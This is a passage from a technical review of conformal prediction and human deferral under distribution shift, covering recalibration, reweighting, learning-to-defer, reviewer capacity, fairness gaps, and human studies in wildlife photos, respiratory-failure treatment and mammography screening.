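| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The other three tasks lost between 8.5 and 18.5 points. In a comparison with records from 2018 and 2019, no task lost more than two points, so ordinary drift does not explain the larger losses. However, the design cannot show that the pandemic caused them.

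After the shift, the models became more confident on the three tasks with the worst losses and less confident on the four others for which Lee measured confidence. An operator who watched only for rising uncertainty would therefore have missed the worst failures. Standard tests for a change in the data raised an alarm on all eight tasks, including the one that lost a tenth of a percentage point of coverage, and their readings had almost no correlation with the loss of coverage. The prostate team's test detected a new laboratory from ten biopsies, but such an alarm does not show how much harm to expect.

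Lee proposes checking, before deployment, what share of the model's total feature importance comes from its most important input. In two of the worst-affected tasks, that input was a document number, and almost none of the numbers in the training data appeared again later. Across 16 tasks, eight from supply chains and eight from other fields, the rank correlation between this share and the loss of coverage was 0.85. A 40% cutoff flagged five of the six tasks that lost more than 15 points, with one false alarm. However, Lee derived the cutoff from the same supply-chain tasks. Only two of the eight other tasks had large losses, and the cutoff flagged one of them. The relationship was also much weaker for random forests and neural networks than for the boosted trees in the main experiment.

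### Recalibrating on local cases

The simplest fix is to compute a new threshold from labelled cases in the new population. The model stays the same, and the guarantee holds again as long as future cases resemble the new calibration set. Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage at the new clinics this way, using 1,000 images.

Yasar and colleagues recalibrated with 37 tumours, but far more cases then went to people. At a 95% target, coverage rose to 98.4% and the system deferred 61% of tumours. At an 80% target, coverage was 89.3% and the system deferred 6.5%. When they used one threshold for both classes, the system deferred 96% of tumours at the 95% target. With 37 calibration cases, the threshold at a 95% target is the largest score, so one tumour that the model gets badly wrong can put both labels in nearly every set.

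### Reweighting the old calibration cases

Reweighting needs no labels from the new population. Each old calibration case gets a weight for how much more common inputs like it have become:

w(x) = density of x in the new population / density of x in the old one.

The threshold is the smallest calibration score at which the accumulated weight reaches a fraction 1 − α of the total weight, which includes the new input's weight.

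Suppose that in the nine-case example the three cases with the largest scores (0.30, 0.45 and 0.70) came from an old scanner, and that the old scanner's share of inputs has since grown from one third to two thirds. Those three cases each get a weight of 2, and the other six each get 0.5. A new input from the old scanner also gets a weight of 2, so the weights total 6 + 3 + 2 = 11. An 80% target requires a cumulative weight of 8.8. Adding the calibration weights from the smallest score to the largest reaches 8.8 only at the last score, so the threshold is 0.70 instead of 0.45. A 90% target requires 9.9, but the calibration weights add up to only 9. The threshold is then infinite, the set contains every label, and the input goes to a person.

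Reweighting assumes that the weights are correct, that the old data include some inputs of every kind that now occurs, and that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested it on seven engineering datasets, where each prediction is a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The hardest tests broke at least one assumption, for example by including concrete older than any specimen in the training data. On these tests, eleven methods that always give a range had average coverages between 40% and 75%. Reweighting abstained on an average of 85% of the points, and its coverage on the rest stayed near 95%. Exact weights led to just as much abstention, because the old data contained too few relevant cases.

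Abstaining is a sensible response to that, but the method doesn't do it reliably. On the concrete data, it covered only 67% of the few points it answered. It also can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels, because the weights depend only on the inputs.

Such a change may explain why reweighting left coverage of the pancreatic tumours at 84.7% when the target was 95%. A classifier using the genes that define the subtypes could barely identify which collection a tumour came from, so there was little difference in inputs to correct. At an 80% target, however, reweighting gave 12% of the tumours an empty set, and the error rate among accepted tumours fell from 14.8% to 6.8%.

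When only the class frequencies have changed, the weights can depend on the class instead of the input. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend this if the new frequencies are known, for instance from a hospital's past records.

### Audited Conformal Prediction

Recalibration restores only average coverage, so a system can still miss most of the inputs that the shift affected. Audited Conformal Prediction tries to find them. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, start from an old model and a small labelled sample from the new population:

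1. Split the sample in two. On the first part, record whether the old model's top label is right.
2. Train a second model, the audit model, to predict this from the input and from signals such as the old model's confidence.
3. Use the audit model's output to build the prediction sets, and calibrate them on the second part of the sample.

When there are two classes, the audit model's estimate replaces the old model's confidence. Suppose the old model gives "tumour" a probability of 0.98, but the audit model estimates that such answers are right 60% of the time. The probabilities of the two labels become 0.60 and 0.40. At a threshold of 0.70, the prediction set includes both labels, so the image goes to a pathologist. The original probabilities would have produced a single label.

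This version guarantees only overall coverage. Another version sorts inputs by the audit model's estimate and guarantees coverage within each group. For groups defined by the old model's true reliability, which nobody knows, the guarantee is weaker:

coverage in group ≥ 1 − α − (1 + α) × P(input sorted wrongly) / P(group).

If the unreliable group makes up 10% of inputs and the audit model misclassifies 2% of all inputs, a 90% coverage target guarantees only 68% coverage in that group.

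Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Camelyon17, with 90% of images from the original hospital and 10% from another. They used 200 to 2,000 labelled images and a 90% coverage target. Ordinary recalibration met the target overall but covered too few of the images where the old model was unreliable. The audited versions covered more of these images with sets of similar average size. Retraining the classifier on the same small sample produced larger sets that hardly distinguished easy images from hard ones. Simulated data with five classes gave similar results.

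The method assumes nothing about the kind of shift, but future cases must resemble the labelled sample. With very few labels, the audit model may be poor, and splitting the sample leaves even fewer cases for each step. The labels must also come from a representative sample, so the cases that the system has already deferred are not suitable.

### Learning from cases that go to a person

If the data keep shifting, a single new sample is not enough. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold after every case, so that sets grow after a miss and shrink after a success. On the three worst supply-chain tasks, Lee found that it recovered between 47 and 72 points of coverage, but the sets became very large. For sales groups, they held at least 74% of the 459 classes. The method also needs the true label after every prediction, which a system that acts without review usually does not get.

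*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. For each input, the system either returns a prediction set or requests the true label from a person, and it receives no feedback on whether the sets it returned were right. It selects inputs for labeling at random, with a fixed probability ε. A set contains every label whose probability is within a margin m of the highest, so it is never empty.

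The system picks m from a fixed list and keeps a running total for each candidate. When a person supplies a label, the system works out which margins would have covered it. A margin that misses the label gets a reward of 0. One that covers it gets 1 − m(1 − β), where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets, so narrower margins get larger rewards and the widest possible one gets β. If the reward is R, the margin's total changes by 1 − (1 − R)/ε after a query and rises by 1 after any other input. With ε = 5%, an average run of 20 inputs includes one query. A margin that always misses loses 19 points at that query and gains one point at each of the other 19 inputs, so its total stays at zero on average, matching its reward of 0. The system is more likely to use margins with higher totals next.

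Over T inputs with M candidate margins and ε = 1/T^(1/3), the guarantee is

expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3),

with every query counted as a miss. For 8,000 inputs and six margins, the system queries 5% of inputs and the bound is 18 percentage points below β. For a million inputs, it queries 1% and the bound is less than four points below. The data can shift in any way, and an opponent who knows the algorithm may even choose them, but only in advance. The guarantee does not cover an opponent who reacts to what the system does.

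In one experiment, a classifier sorted requests to a language model into 14 classes, one for safe requests and 13 for different risks. It was trained on ordinary requests and was right on 79% of those, but on only 59% of 6,404 requests that people or programs had reworded to evade such filters. With β = 0.75 and 64 margins, the query method reached 72% coverage on the reworded requests, with an average of three labels per set. Adaptive conformal inference reached the same coverage with somewhat smaller sets, but it used every label, while the query method used about 5% of them.

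Queries must be chosen at random so that people also label some inputs that look easy, because labels from ordinary deferrals don't reveal confident mistakes. In the kidney study, querying a random 5% of patients would have produced about five labels, and at an error rate of 76%, three or four of them would have contradicted the model.

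## When high model error on deferred inputs is acceptable

When a system defers an input, it does not act on the model's answer, so a wrong answer there does no direct harm. High error on deferred inputs can even be a good sign. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) argues that a good system should be right on the cases it keeps and defer those it would have got wrong. Deferring mostly cases the model had already solved wastes reviewers' time.

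High model error on deferred inputs means that the system has picked out cases the model tends to get wrong. Suppose a model is wrong on 7.7% of all inputs and the system defers 15% of them. If the system chose those inputs at random, the model would be wrong on 7.7% of both the deferred and the accepted inputs. If the model is instead wrong on 40% of the deferred inputs, it is wrong on only 2% of the accepted ones, because 0.85 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.077.

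It does not mean that those cases end up with the right answer, which depends on the person:

total error = answer rate × selective risk + deferral rate × human error on deferred inputs.

Out of 1,000 inputs, the system above accepts 850 and gets 17 wrong. If a person gets 12% of the other 150 wrong, that adds 18 errors, for a total error of 3.5%. The model alone would have made 60 errors on those 150, for a total of 7.7%. But if the person gets 45% of them wrong, total error is 8.5%, and the system would do better without deferral. The break-even point is 40%, the model's own error rate on the deferred inputs. A the model's error rate on these inputs rises, it becomes easier for a person to do better, but people may also struggle with the cases that are hard for a model.

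Average error rates can hide inputs that the system should have kept. Suppose the system defers 150 inputs. On one half, the model is wrong 70% of the time and the person 10%. On the other half, the model is wrong 10% of the time and the person 14%. The averages are still 40% for the model and 12% for the person, but returning the second half to the model would prevent three errors and avoid 75 reviews.

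The argument also assumes that nobody uses the model's answer on a deferred input. If reviewers see that answer and tend to follow it, they will repeat the model's errors.

### A rule for one case

Let m be the probability that the model is wrong on a particular input, and h the probability that the person is. An error costs C and a review costs R. Answering has an expected cost of mC, and deferring has an expected cost of hC + R, so the system should defer when

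m − h > R / C.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) applies the same rule to numerical predictions, where consulting an expert is worthwhile if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee.

If an error costs $1,000 and a review costs $50, an input should go to the person only when the model's chance of error, m, exceeds the person's, h, by more than five percentage points. An input with m = 0.40 and h = 0.12 should be deferred. One with m = 0.15 and h = 0.12 should not, even though the person is slightly more accurate. Chow's rule is the special case in which the reviewer is perfect (h = 0). It defers every input on which the model is less than 95% sure. With a reviewer who is wrong on 12% of all inputs, that cutoff falls to 83%. The system should also keep a case on which its model is no better than a coin flip if the person would be guessing too.

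The range of cases worth deferring changes when some errors are worse than others. For example, a missed disease might count as a loss of 10, a false alarm as 1 and a review as 0.5. If the probability of disease is p, answering "healthy" has an expected loss of 10p and answering "diseased" has an expected loss of 1 − p. With a perfect reviewer, deferral is worthwhile when both exceed 0.5, so p must be between 5% and 50%. If the reviewer is wrong on 18% of both healthy and diseased patients, the range shrinks to about 8–12%. Once the reviewer's error rate exceeds 22.5%, no case is worth deferring.

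Ordinary conformal sets don't account for these costs. With the threshold of 0.70 from the nine-case example, the system defers patients with p between 30% and 70%. It defers some patients it should treat as diseased, and it classifies patients with a 20% chance of disease as healthy without review.

### The 2026 cost benchmark

Class-conditional thresholds can move the deferred range towards the rare class. Singh and colleagues tested them with the same error penalties, 10 for missing a rare case and 1 for a false alarm. Their benchmark has 3,150 runs across 15 datasets, seven kinds of classifier, three ways of adjusting the probabilities and ten random seeds.

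At a 90% target, class-conditional thresholds raised average coverage of the rare class from 30.5% to 92.2% and the deferral rate from 12.5% to 38.3%. The average set held 1.36 labels, which implies that about 37% of sets held both labels and 1% were empty. A two-label set covers a rare case without identifying it, so a person still has to recognise it. If the entire 61.7-point gain came from such sets, reviewers who are wrong on 18% of cases would lose about 11 of those points.

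The break-even review cost is the most that a review can cost before deferral stops saving money:

break-even cost = (error cost without deferral − error cost with deferral) / deferral rate.

Singh and colleagues report that a review is worth up to 0.82 times the cost of a false alarm when the cost of a missed rare case is 5, and up to 4.35 times when it is 50. If a false alarm costs $100, those limits are $82 and $435.

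The formula assumes a perfect reviewer, so a deferred case costs only the review. Under the same assumption, and with a review cost of 0.5, a version that also weighs costs when choosing what to defer had an average cost of 0.313 per case. It was compared with a classifier that answers every case and has its cutoff tuned to the error costs. The paper's text gives that classifier's average cost as 0.510, a saving of 39%, but the main results table gives 0.340, a saving of 8%. Review costs can't explain the difference, because this classifier never defers. The saving also varied by dataset, from 13.6% for credit card defaults to 65.3% for failing truck parts.

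Singh and colleagues found that deferral saved money as long as reviewers were wrong on fewer than 18% of cases. They assumed that reviewers had the same error rate on every case, easy or hard. A hospital should therefore compare the 18% limit with its doctors' error rate on deferred cases, which may be much higher than their usual rate.

### Learning to defer

Learning-to-defer methods use records of people's past answers to decide whether a model or a person should handle each input. David Madras and colleagues proposed the modern form in 2018. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version that trains a classifier and a second model that predicts when the person will be wrong. It defers when the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the person, which is the rule above with no review cost.

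A more ambitious version trains the classifier and the deferral rule together to minimise total error. The best classifier for a team can be a poor one on its own. Suppose 60% of inputs are of type A and 40% of type B, and a person is wrong on 20% of A and 5% of B. We can train one of two simple classifiers:

| Classifier | Error on A | Error on B | Error alone | Total error if the person decides B |
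|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 15% | 15% | 15% | 11% |
| Specialised | 2% | 50% | 21.2% | 3.2% |

Joint training would favour the specialised classifier, which is wrong on half of the inputs it defers. This high error is deliberate, because sacrificing accuracy on B improves accuracy on A. However, it makes the classifier a very poor backup when the person is unavailable.

Finding such a pair is hard in theory. Mozannar and colleagues study the case where the classifier and the deferral rule are both linear, meaning each splits the inputs with a flat boundary. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a pair noticeably better than guessing, even if a perfect pair exists. The researchers offer an exact method for moderately sized problems and a faster, approximate one for larger problems. Both methods need training examples with a true label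 and a separate answer from the person, and such examples are expensive to collect.

### Deferring before building the sets

*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) combines learned deferral with conformal prediction. A person can receive a prediction set as advice, but decides without one on deferred inputs.

1. Train a policy that chooses which inputs to defer.
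2. Remove the calibration cases that the policy would defer, and compute the conformal threshold from the rest.
3. Apply the policy to each new input, and build a set only if the policy does not defer it.

The policy is fixed before calibration, so coverage is at least 1 − α among non-deferred inputs. Deferring the inputs with the largest sets after calibration would not give this guarantee, and the person might do no better than the model on those inputs.

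Babbar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100 with a simulated expert who was right on 70% of images. Deferring 20% of images reduced the average prediction set for the rest from 3.75 labels to 2.36. The classifier was right on 73.0% of the images it kept, compared with 65.2% of all images when it deferred none. If its accuracy on all images was about the same in both cases, it would have been right on about 34% of the deferred images. The expert did much better on those, and the combined accuracy was 72.3%.

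They also offer a proof that the sets for non-deferred inputs contain fewer wrong labels on average if the model's average loss is lower on those inputs. The proof has a gap, because it assumes that a better average score means a better conformal threshold. The threshold depends on the worst-fitting cases, which may not improve when the average does. In the experiments, the sets did shrink at every deferral rate tested.

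In a test with 60 people, one group saw ordinary conformal sets for 15 images. The other group saw smaller sets for 12 of those images and no set for the three that the policy deferred. Accuracy was 67% in the first group and 76% in the second. Accuracy on the 12 non-deferred images was 81% and 88%, respectively, a difference just short of statistical significance.

These figures imply that, on the three deferred images, people were right about 28% of the time without a set and about 11% with one. But Babbar and colleagues chose deferred images whose ordinary sets missed the true label. In normal use, a deferral policy would also withhold many sets that contain the true label, so the experiment probably overstates the benefit of deferral.

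### Choosing among experts

When several people are available, a system can use the prediction set to decide whom to ask. *No Need for Learning to Defer* does this without training a deferral model. The system accepts the label if the set contains only one. If the set contains several labels, the system looks up each expert's past answers, keeps the cases where both the true label and the expert's answer are in the set, and picks the expert with the highest accuracy on those cases.

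When a prediction set is empty and the score is one minus the probability, the method defers to the expert with the best overall record. With cumulative-probability scores, it uses the model's answer instead, because empty sets then usually occur on the inputs where the model's confidence is highest.

In a test with simulated experts, one of the models was right on 81.2% of skin lesion photographs and the best expert on 80.6%. Together they were right on 89.6%, with 39% of images going to experts. The strongest learned method was right on 89.2% and deferred only 15%, but it needed 8,000 labelled answers from each expert instead of 840.

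The selection rule is flawed because it ignores answers outside the set. Suppose the set is "melanoma or mole", and two experts have each seen 100 such cases. The first named some other disease in 60 and was right in 38 of the remaining 40, for a score of 95%. The second always named one of the two and was right in 90, for a score of 90%. The rule would choose the first expert, who was right in only 38% of all the cases. Counting answers outside the set as errors would fix this.

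*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejon and Nalisnick, 2023) uses conformal prediction to choose a group of experts to consult instead of a single one.

The routing decision can be uncertain because it depends on estimates of how often each person is wrong. If a reviewer was wrong in 6 of 50 past cases, the estimated error rate is 12%, with a standard error of almost five percentage points. Fang and Nalisnick (2026) therefore build a conformal set for the routing decision in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*. The set can contain "model", "person" or both. They report safer decisions on tasks from image classification to hate speech detection.

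Estimates of who will be right are least reliable for inputs unlike the training data. Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, first builds a prediction set from density scores. If the set is empty, the case goes to the available expert with the best average record. Learned deferral assigns the remaining cases.

Pearson tested this on bank account applications that another model had flagged as possible fraud, adding random noise to 20% of them. Five simulated experts could review 40% of the applications. With the strongest noise, the loss per 100 applications, counting each missed fraud as 1, was 4.83, compared with 5.89 for learned deferral alone. When the noise affected only numerical features, the loss was 5.06, compared with 5.07. The strongest noise also replaced values such as employment status at random half the time, so the altered applications were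 probably easier to detect than a real change in fraudsters' behaviour.

### Limits on reviewers' time

High model error on deferred inputs becomes harmful if reviewers run out of time and the system uses the model's predictions instead. In the opening example, suppose reviewers can handle only 100 of the 150 deferred inputs. They make 12 errors, and the model makes 20 on the other 50. With the 17 errors on accepted inputs, the total is 49, which raises the overall error rate from 3.5% to 4.9%.

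Mozannar and colleagues account for limited reviewer time by capping the deferral rate during training. If the model is already fixed, reviewers' time is best spent on the inputs where the model's expected error m exceeds the human's expected error h by the most. These may not be the inputs with the largest m. Reviewing a case with m = 0.30 and h = 0.05 reduces expected error more than reviewing one with m = 0.50 and h = 0.45.

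A review team that can keep up on average may still build up a backlog. Singh and colleagues model review as a queue, which keeps growing unless cases arrive more slowly than the team can review them. Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases a day and each reviewer can handle 60. The class-conditional sets defer 38.3% of cases, which would require seven reviewers. The cost-weighing version deferred 71.9% in the main results table, or 719 cases a day. Twelve reviewers could handle 720, but if cases arrived at random times, the wait would be very long.

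Their remedy is to raise α when reviewers are overloaded, so that fewer sets hold two labels. But in a two-class system without empty sets, raising α from 0.05 to 0.10 roughly doubles the number of wrong answers that nobody reviews.

A fixed penalty for deferral is also unrealistic when there is a queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty depend on how busy the experts are, so the system might defer an input only when they have a light workload. It learns its policy from the experts' answers, which arrive late and only for the cases it deferred.

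Reviewers may also make more mistakes as they get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) bases each decision on the input and the work the person has already done, and keeps the number of deferrals between a lower and an upper limit. If every review makes the next one slightly less accurate, the one-case rule defers too much early in a shift because it ignores the effect on later cases.

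The methods so far mostly estimate each person's ability from past records. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that instead learns who is good at what while assigning cases, and limits each person's long-run share of them.

### Unequal deferral between groups

Reviews take time, so a group with more deferrals waits longer for decisions. *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (2025) argues that a system can't give two groups equal coverage and equal deferral rates if the predicted outcome is more common in one group. The paper compares one shared threshold with a separate threshold for each group, such as men and women, on six two-class datasets, with a 90% target. The table gives the difference between the groups in percentage points, first with the shared threshold and then with separate ones.

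| Dataset | Coverage gap | Deferral gap |
|---|---|---|
| Income (American Community Survey) | 0.8 → 0.8 | 3.4 → 5.4 |
| Income (Adult) | 5.0 → 1.2 | 5.1 → 12.9 |
| Bank marketing | 2.0 → 1.1 | 0.0 → 3.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 1.8 → 3.3 | 5.7 → 10.8 |
| Credit risk, Germany | 3.5 → 5.7 | 6.1 → 24.7 |
| Credit default, Taiwan | 1.1 → 1.3 | 3.4 → 7.7 |

The deferral gap grew in all six datasets, but the evidence on coverage is much weaker. The paper reports that separate thresholds reduced the average coverage gap by 26%, from 3.2 points to 2.3, but the rows in its table average 2.4 and 2.2, a reduction of about 6%. The coverage gap shrank in only two datasets and grew in three. Small samples probably explain part of this. The German dataset had only about 100 calibration cases for both groups together, so the separate thresholds depended heavily on chance.

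The paper proves its impossibility result only under certain conditions. A difference between groups in how common the outcome is does not create the conflict by itself. Suppose a calibrated model gives its top label a probability of 90% for 80% of each group and 60% for the rest. The top label is always "no" in group A and always "yes" in group B, so the true answer is "yes" for 16% of A and 84% of B. If a label needs a probability of at least 40% to enter the prediction set, the system defers 20% of each group and covers 92% of each.

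Equal coverage and equal deferral conflict when the model separates easy cases from hard ones better in one group than in the other. With two classes and no empty sets, 90% coverage means that the model gives 10% of each group a wrong single label. If the groups also have the same deferral rate, they must have the same selective risk, so the model has to be able to reach that risk in both groups at that deferral rate. Better data on the harder group could make this possible.

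A requirement of at least 90% coverage in each group is compatible with equal deferral rates. Suppose one group needs 30% deferral to reach 90% coverage and the other needs only 10%. Deferring 30% of both groups meets the requirement, and coverage in the easier group rises above 90%. The drawback is extra reviews for people whose cases the model could have handled.

Equal coverage can also make the benefit of prediction sets less equal. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports randomised trials in which people did three classification tasks with or without prediction sets. The sets improved accuracy by different amounts in different groups of cases, and the differences were largest when the sets had equal coverage across groups. Cresswell and colleagues explain that equalising coverage makes the sets larger for the harder group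 and smaller for the easier one, and smaller sets help people more. They recommend equalising average set sizes instead.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, reached a similar conclusion across more datasets, using language models in place of people. They often balanced accuracy and fairness well by sharing one threshold among labels of similar difficulty, without using group membership. In a two-class system without empty sets, the average set size is one plus the deferral rate, so equal average sizes mean equal deferral rates. But people in the trials saw the prediction set and decided every case themselves, so the results do not show what happens when a system answers the single-label cases itself.

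For such a system, the total-error formula shows how unequal deferral affects each group. With two classes, no empty sets and a miss rate of exactly α in each group,

total error in a group = α + deferral rate × human error on that group's deferred inputs.

Suppose α = 0.10 and reviewers are wrong on 12% of deferred inputs in both groups. The group with 30% deferral has a total error of 13.6%, and the group with 10% deferral has 11.2%. If reviewers are instead wrong on 15% of deferred inputs in the first group and 5% in the second, the totals are 14.5% and 10.5%. At these deferral rates, the totals are equal only if reviewers make no mistakes in either group or their error rate is three times as high in the second group as in the first.

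Mozannar and colleagues show how to require equal total error across groups during training. Meeting this requirement can make deferral rates even more unequal. If reviewers are more accurate than the model on the harder group's borderline cases, sending them more of those cases lowers that group's error, and sending them fewer to equalise deferral rates would raise it.

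## How well people decide the cases they are handed

To calculate a system's total error, we need people's error rate on deferred cases. Many evaluations take this rate from past records of people working alone. It can be inaccurate because people may do worse on deferred cases than on ordinary ones, and they may decide differently once they know a model has declined to answer.

### Wildlife photographs

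Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested both possibilities on the task of deciding whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. The system deferred every photograph whose model score fell within one interval, which the researchers chose to maximize the combined accuracy of the model and people. This rule, which was not conformal, deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs. The model was right on 97.8% of the accepted photographs and 57.7% of the deferred ones.

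The researchers then showed 80 deferred photographs to 198 people recruited online. They picked the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four kinds of message. The table gives their accuracy. The figures for photographs shown with the model's answer are approximate, because they come from published averages.

| | Model's answer hidden | Model's answer shown |
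|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

The volunteers who first labelled the photographs were each right about 96% of the time, judged against the group's consensus. The online participants did far worse on the deferred photographs, partly because people and the model struggled with the same ones. They were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong. The model is right on 57.7% of the natural mix of deferred photographs, so these rates give a human accuracy of about 60% on that mix. Deferral would then raise accuracy on those photographs by about two percentage points, whereas an estimate based on the volunteers' usual accuracy would put the gain at 38.

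Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants took the message to mean the photograph was hard and concentrated more, but they did not measure response times to check.

Showing people the model's answer made them less accurate. Seeing only the answer lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points on photographs the model got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on those it got right. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so a correct answer could help them less. They also followed the model more when they were unsure, and they are likely to be unsure often on deferred inputs.

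The researchers do not expect the same pattern in every dataset or group of people. Two wildlife experts took the same survey, and the deferral message helped both, but the combined effect of the two kinds of message was somewhat different.

### Clinicians and withheld predictions

A deferral message can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) used an online survey to ask 259 clinicians in nine US states how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure, based on descriptions of 45 real patients. The three common causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Each has its own treatment, and a patient can have any combination of them. A model made a separate prediction for each cause.

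Every clinician saw nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's predictions. The remaining 134 saw only some of the predictions and, in place of the rest, a message that the model deferred to them. The clinicians made every decision themselves.

The rule for withholding predictions relied on the true diagnoses, so no hospital could use it, and it was not conformal. Of 135 predictions, it could withhold 28, which had an average accuracy of 10%. Both groups always saw the other 107, which had an average accuracy of 91%. This near-ideal rule let the researchers study how clinicians react to deferral without the errors of a realistic rule. A real system would also withhold many correct predictions, as the wildlife system did, so withholding would help less.

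The table covers only the 28 predictions that the system could withhold. A false positive means the clinician gave an unneeded treatment, and a false negative means the clinician did not give a needed one.

| | Treatment accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| All predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Inaccurate predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

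Clinicians' accuracy fell by 12 points when they saw the wrong predictions, and withholding them recovered five of those points. The remaining seven-point loss was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments (false negatives) was. Missed treatments stayed as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, while unneeded treatments returned to their original level. Jabbour and colleagues note that in acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

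The researchers offer two explanations for the missed treatments but tested neither. Clinicians may have taken deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, although they first had to confirm that it did not mean this. They may also have given more weight to the causes whose predictions they could still see. The second explanation would fit the better result with wildlife photographs, where participants answered only one question and had no other predictions to distract them.

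The two studies also used different baselines. The wildlife participants knew throughout that a model was involved. The clinicians knew from the start that the study was about decision-support tools, but the researchers introduced the model only after the baseline cases. Because the baseline cases always came first, tiredness may have contributed to the later errors. If tired clinicians had simply prescribed less, false positives should have fallen too. False positives did not fall, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule this explanation out (95% confidence interval 19% to 68%).

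Experience with similar tools may help. The false-negative rate under deferral was 13 points above the baseline among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, and two points above it among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

A simulation based on clinicians working alone would have given a human error rate of 38% on these predictions, but the actual rate with the deferral message was 45%. Deferral still led to far fewer errors than acting on the model's predictions, about 90% of which were wrong.

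### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. Several research groups have studied what happens if AI handles the clearest ones alone. These groups used thresholds on risk or uncertainty, not conformal sets, to select those mammograms.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), an early example funded by the AI's developer, evaluates a system that labels a mammogram normal if its score is below a lower threshold and issues a warning if the score is above an upper one. The system refers everything in between to a radiologist without showing its own assessment. On 82,851 mammograms from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data, a single radiologist found 87.2% of the cancers and correctly cleared 93.4% of the healthy women. The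 AI alone did worse on both measures (84.6% and 91.3%), and the combination did better than either (89.8% and 94.3%). In the combined system, the AI correctly labelled 63.0% of mammograms as normal.

These results come from a simulation in which Leibig and colleagues used the radiologists' recorded readings for referred mammograms and assumed that radiologists would accept every confident result from the AI. The simulation could not show whether radiologists would read differently if they knew the AI had already removed the easy cases. The data also included only cancers that screening had found, so they could not show how many cancers the whole programme missed.

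RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a similar simulation by Sarah Verboom and colleagues, with 41,469 mammograms from Utrecht. They used half of the data to set the thresholds and half to test them. Their AI estimates the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty is low, the AI either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram.

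The AI was certain about 38% of the mammograms. On these, it found 85.4% of cancers, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists. It would have made 19% of the recall decisions without any radiologist, although Verboom notes that most women want at least one to read their mammogram. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so the AI would defer their mammograms more often.

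In a prospective trial in Córdoba, Spain, Elías-Cabot and colleagues had AI label low-risk mammograms normal without a radiologist, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support (OncoDaily, *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*). The trial applied this strategy and standard double reading in parallel to 31,301 women, according to the abstract on cancer.fr. Radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower with AI. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that detection rose by 15% and recall by almost as much.

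In a Swedish randomised trial with over 100,000 women, radiologists read every mammogram. According to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast*, one read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the trial's results, which the table compares with those from Utrecht and Córdoba.

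| Study | Who reads the clearest mammograms | Radiologists' workload | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht, simulation | AI alone | 38% lower | 6.6, compared with 6.7 | 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 |
| Córdoba, trial | AI alone, if low risk | 63.6% lower | 15% more | almost 15% more |
| Sweden, trial | One radiologist, with AI | 44.3% lower | 6.1, compared with 5.1 | false positives unchanged at 1.5% |

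The extra cancers in Córdoba must have been found in the mammograms that radiologists read with AI support, because the AI labelled every mammogram it read alone as normal. The trial therefore tested deferral and AI assistance together, and its results do not show how well radiologists would read the deferred cases without help.

Deferral also implies a different cancer risk in Córdoba than in Utrecht. The Córdoba system removed about two-thirds of mammograms because they looked normal, so cancer should have been up to three times as common among the rest as among all mammograms. A radiologist who knows this has reason to recall more women. In Utrecht, the AI removed both clearly normal and clearly suspicious mammograms, and cancer was slightly less common among the deferred mammograms (8.6 per 1,000) than among the others (9.8).

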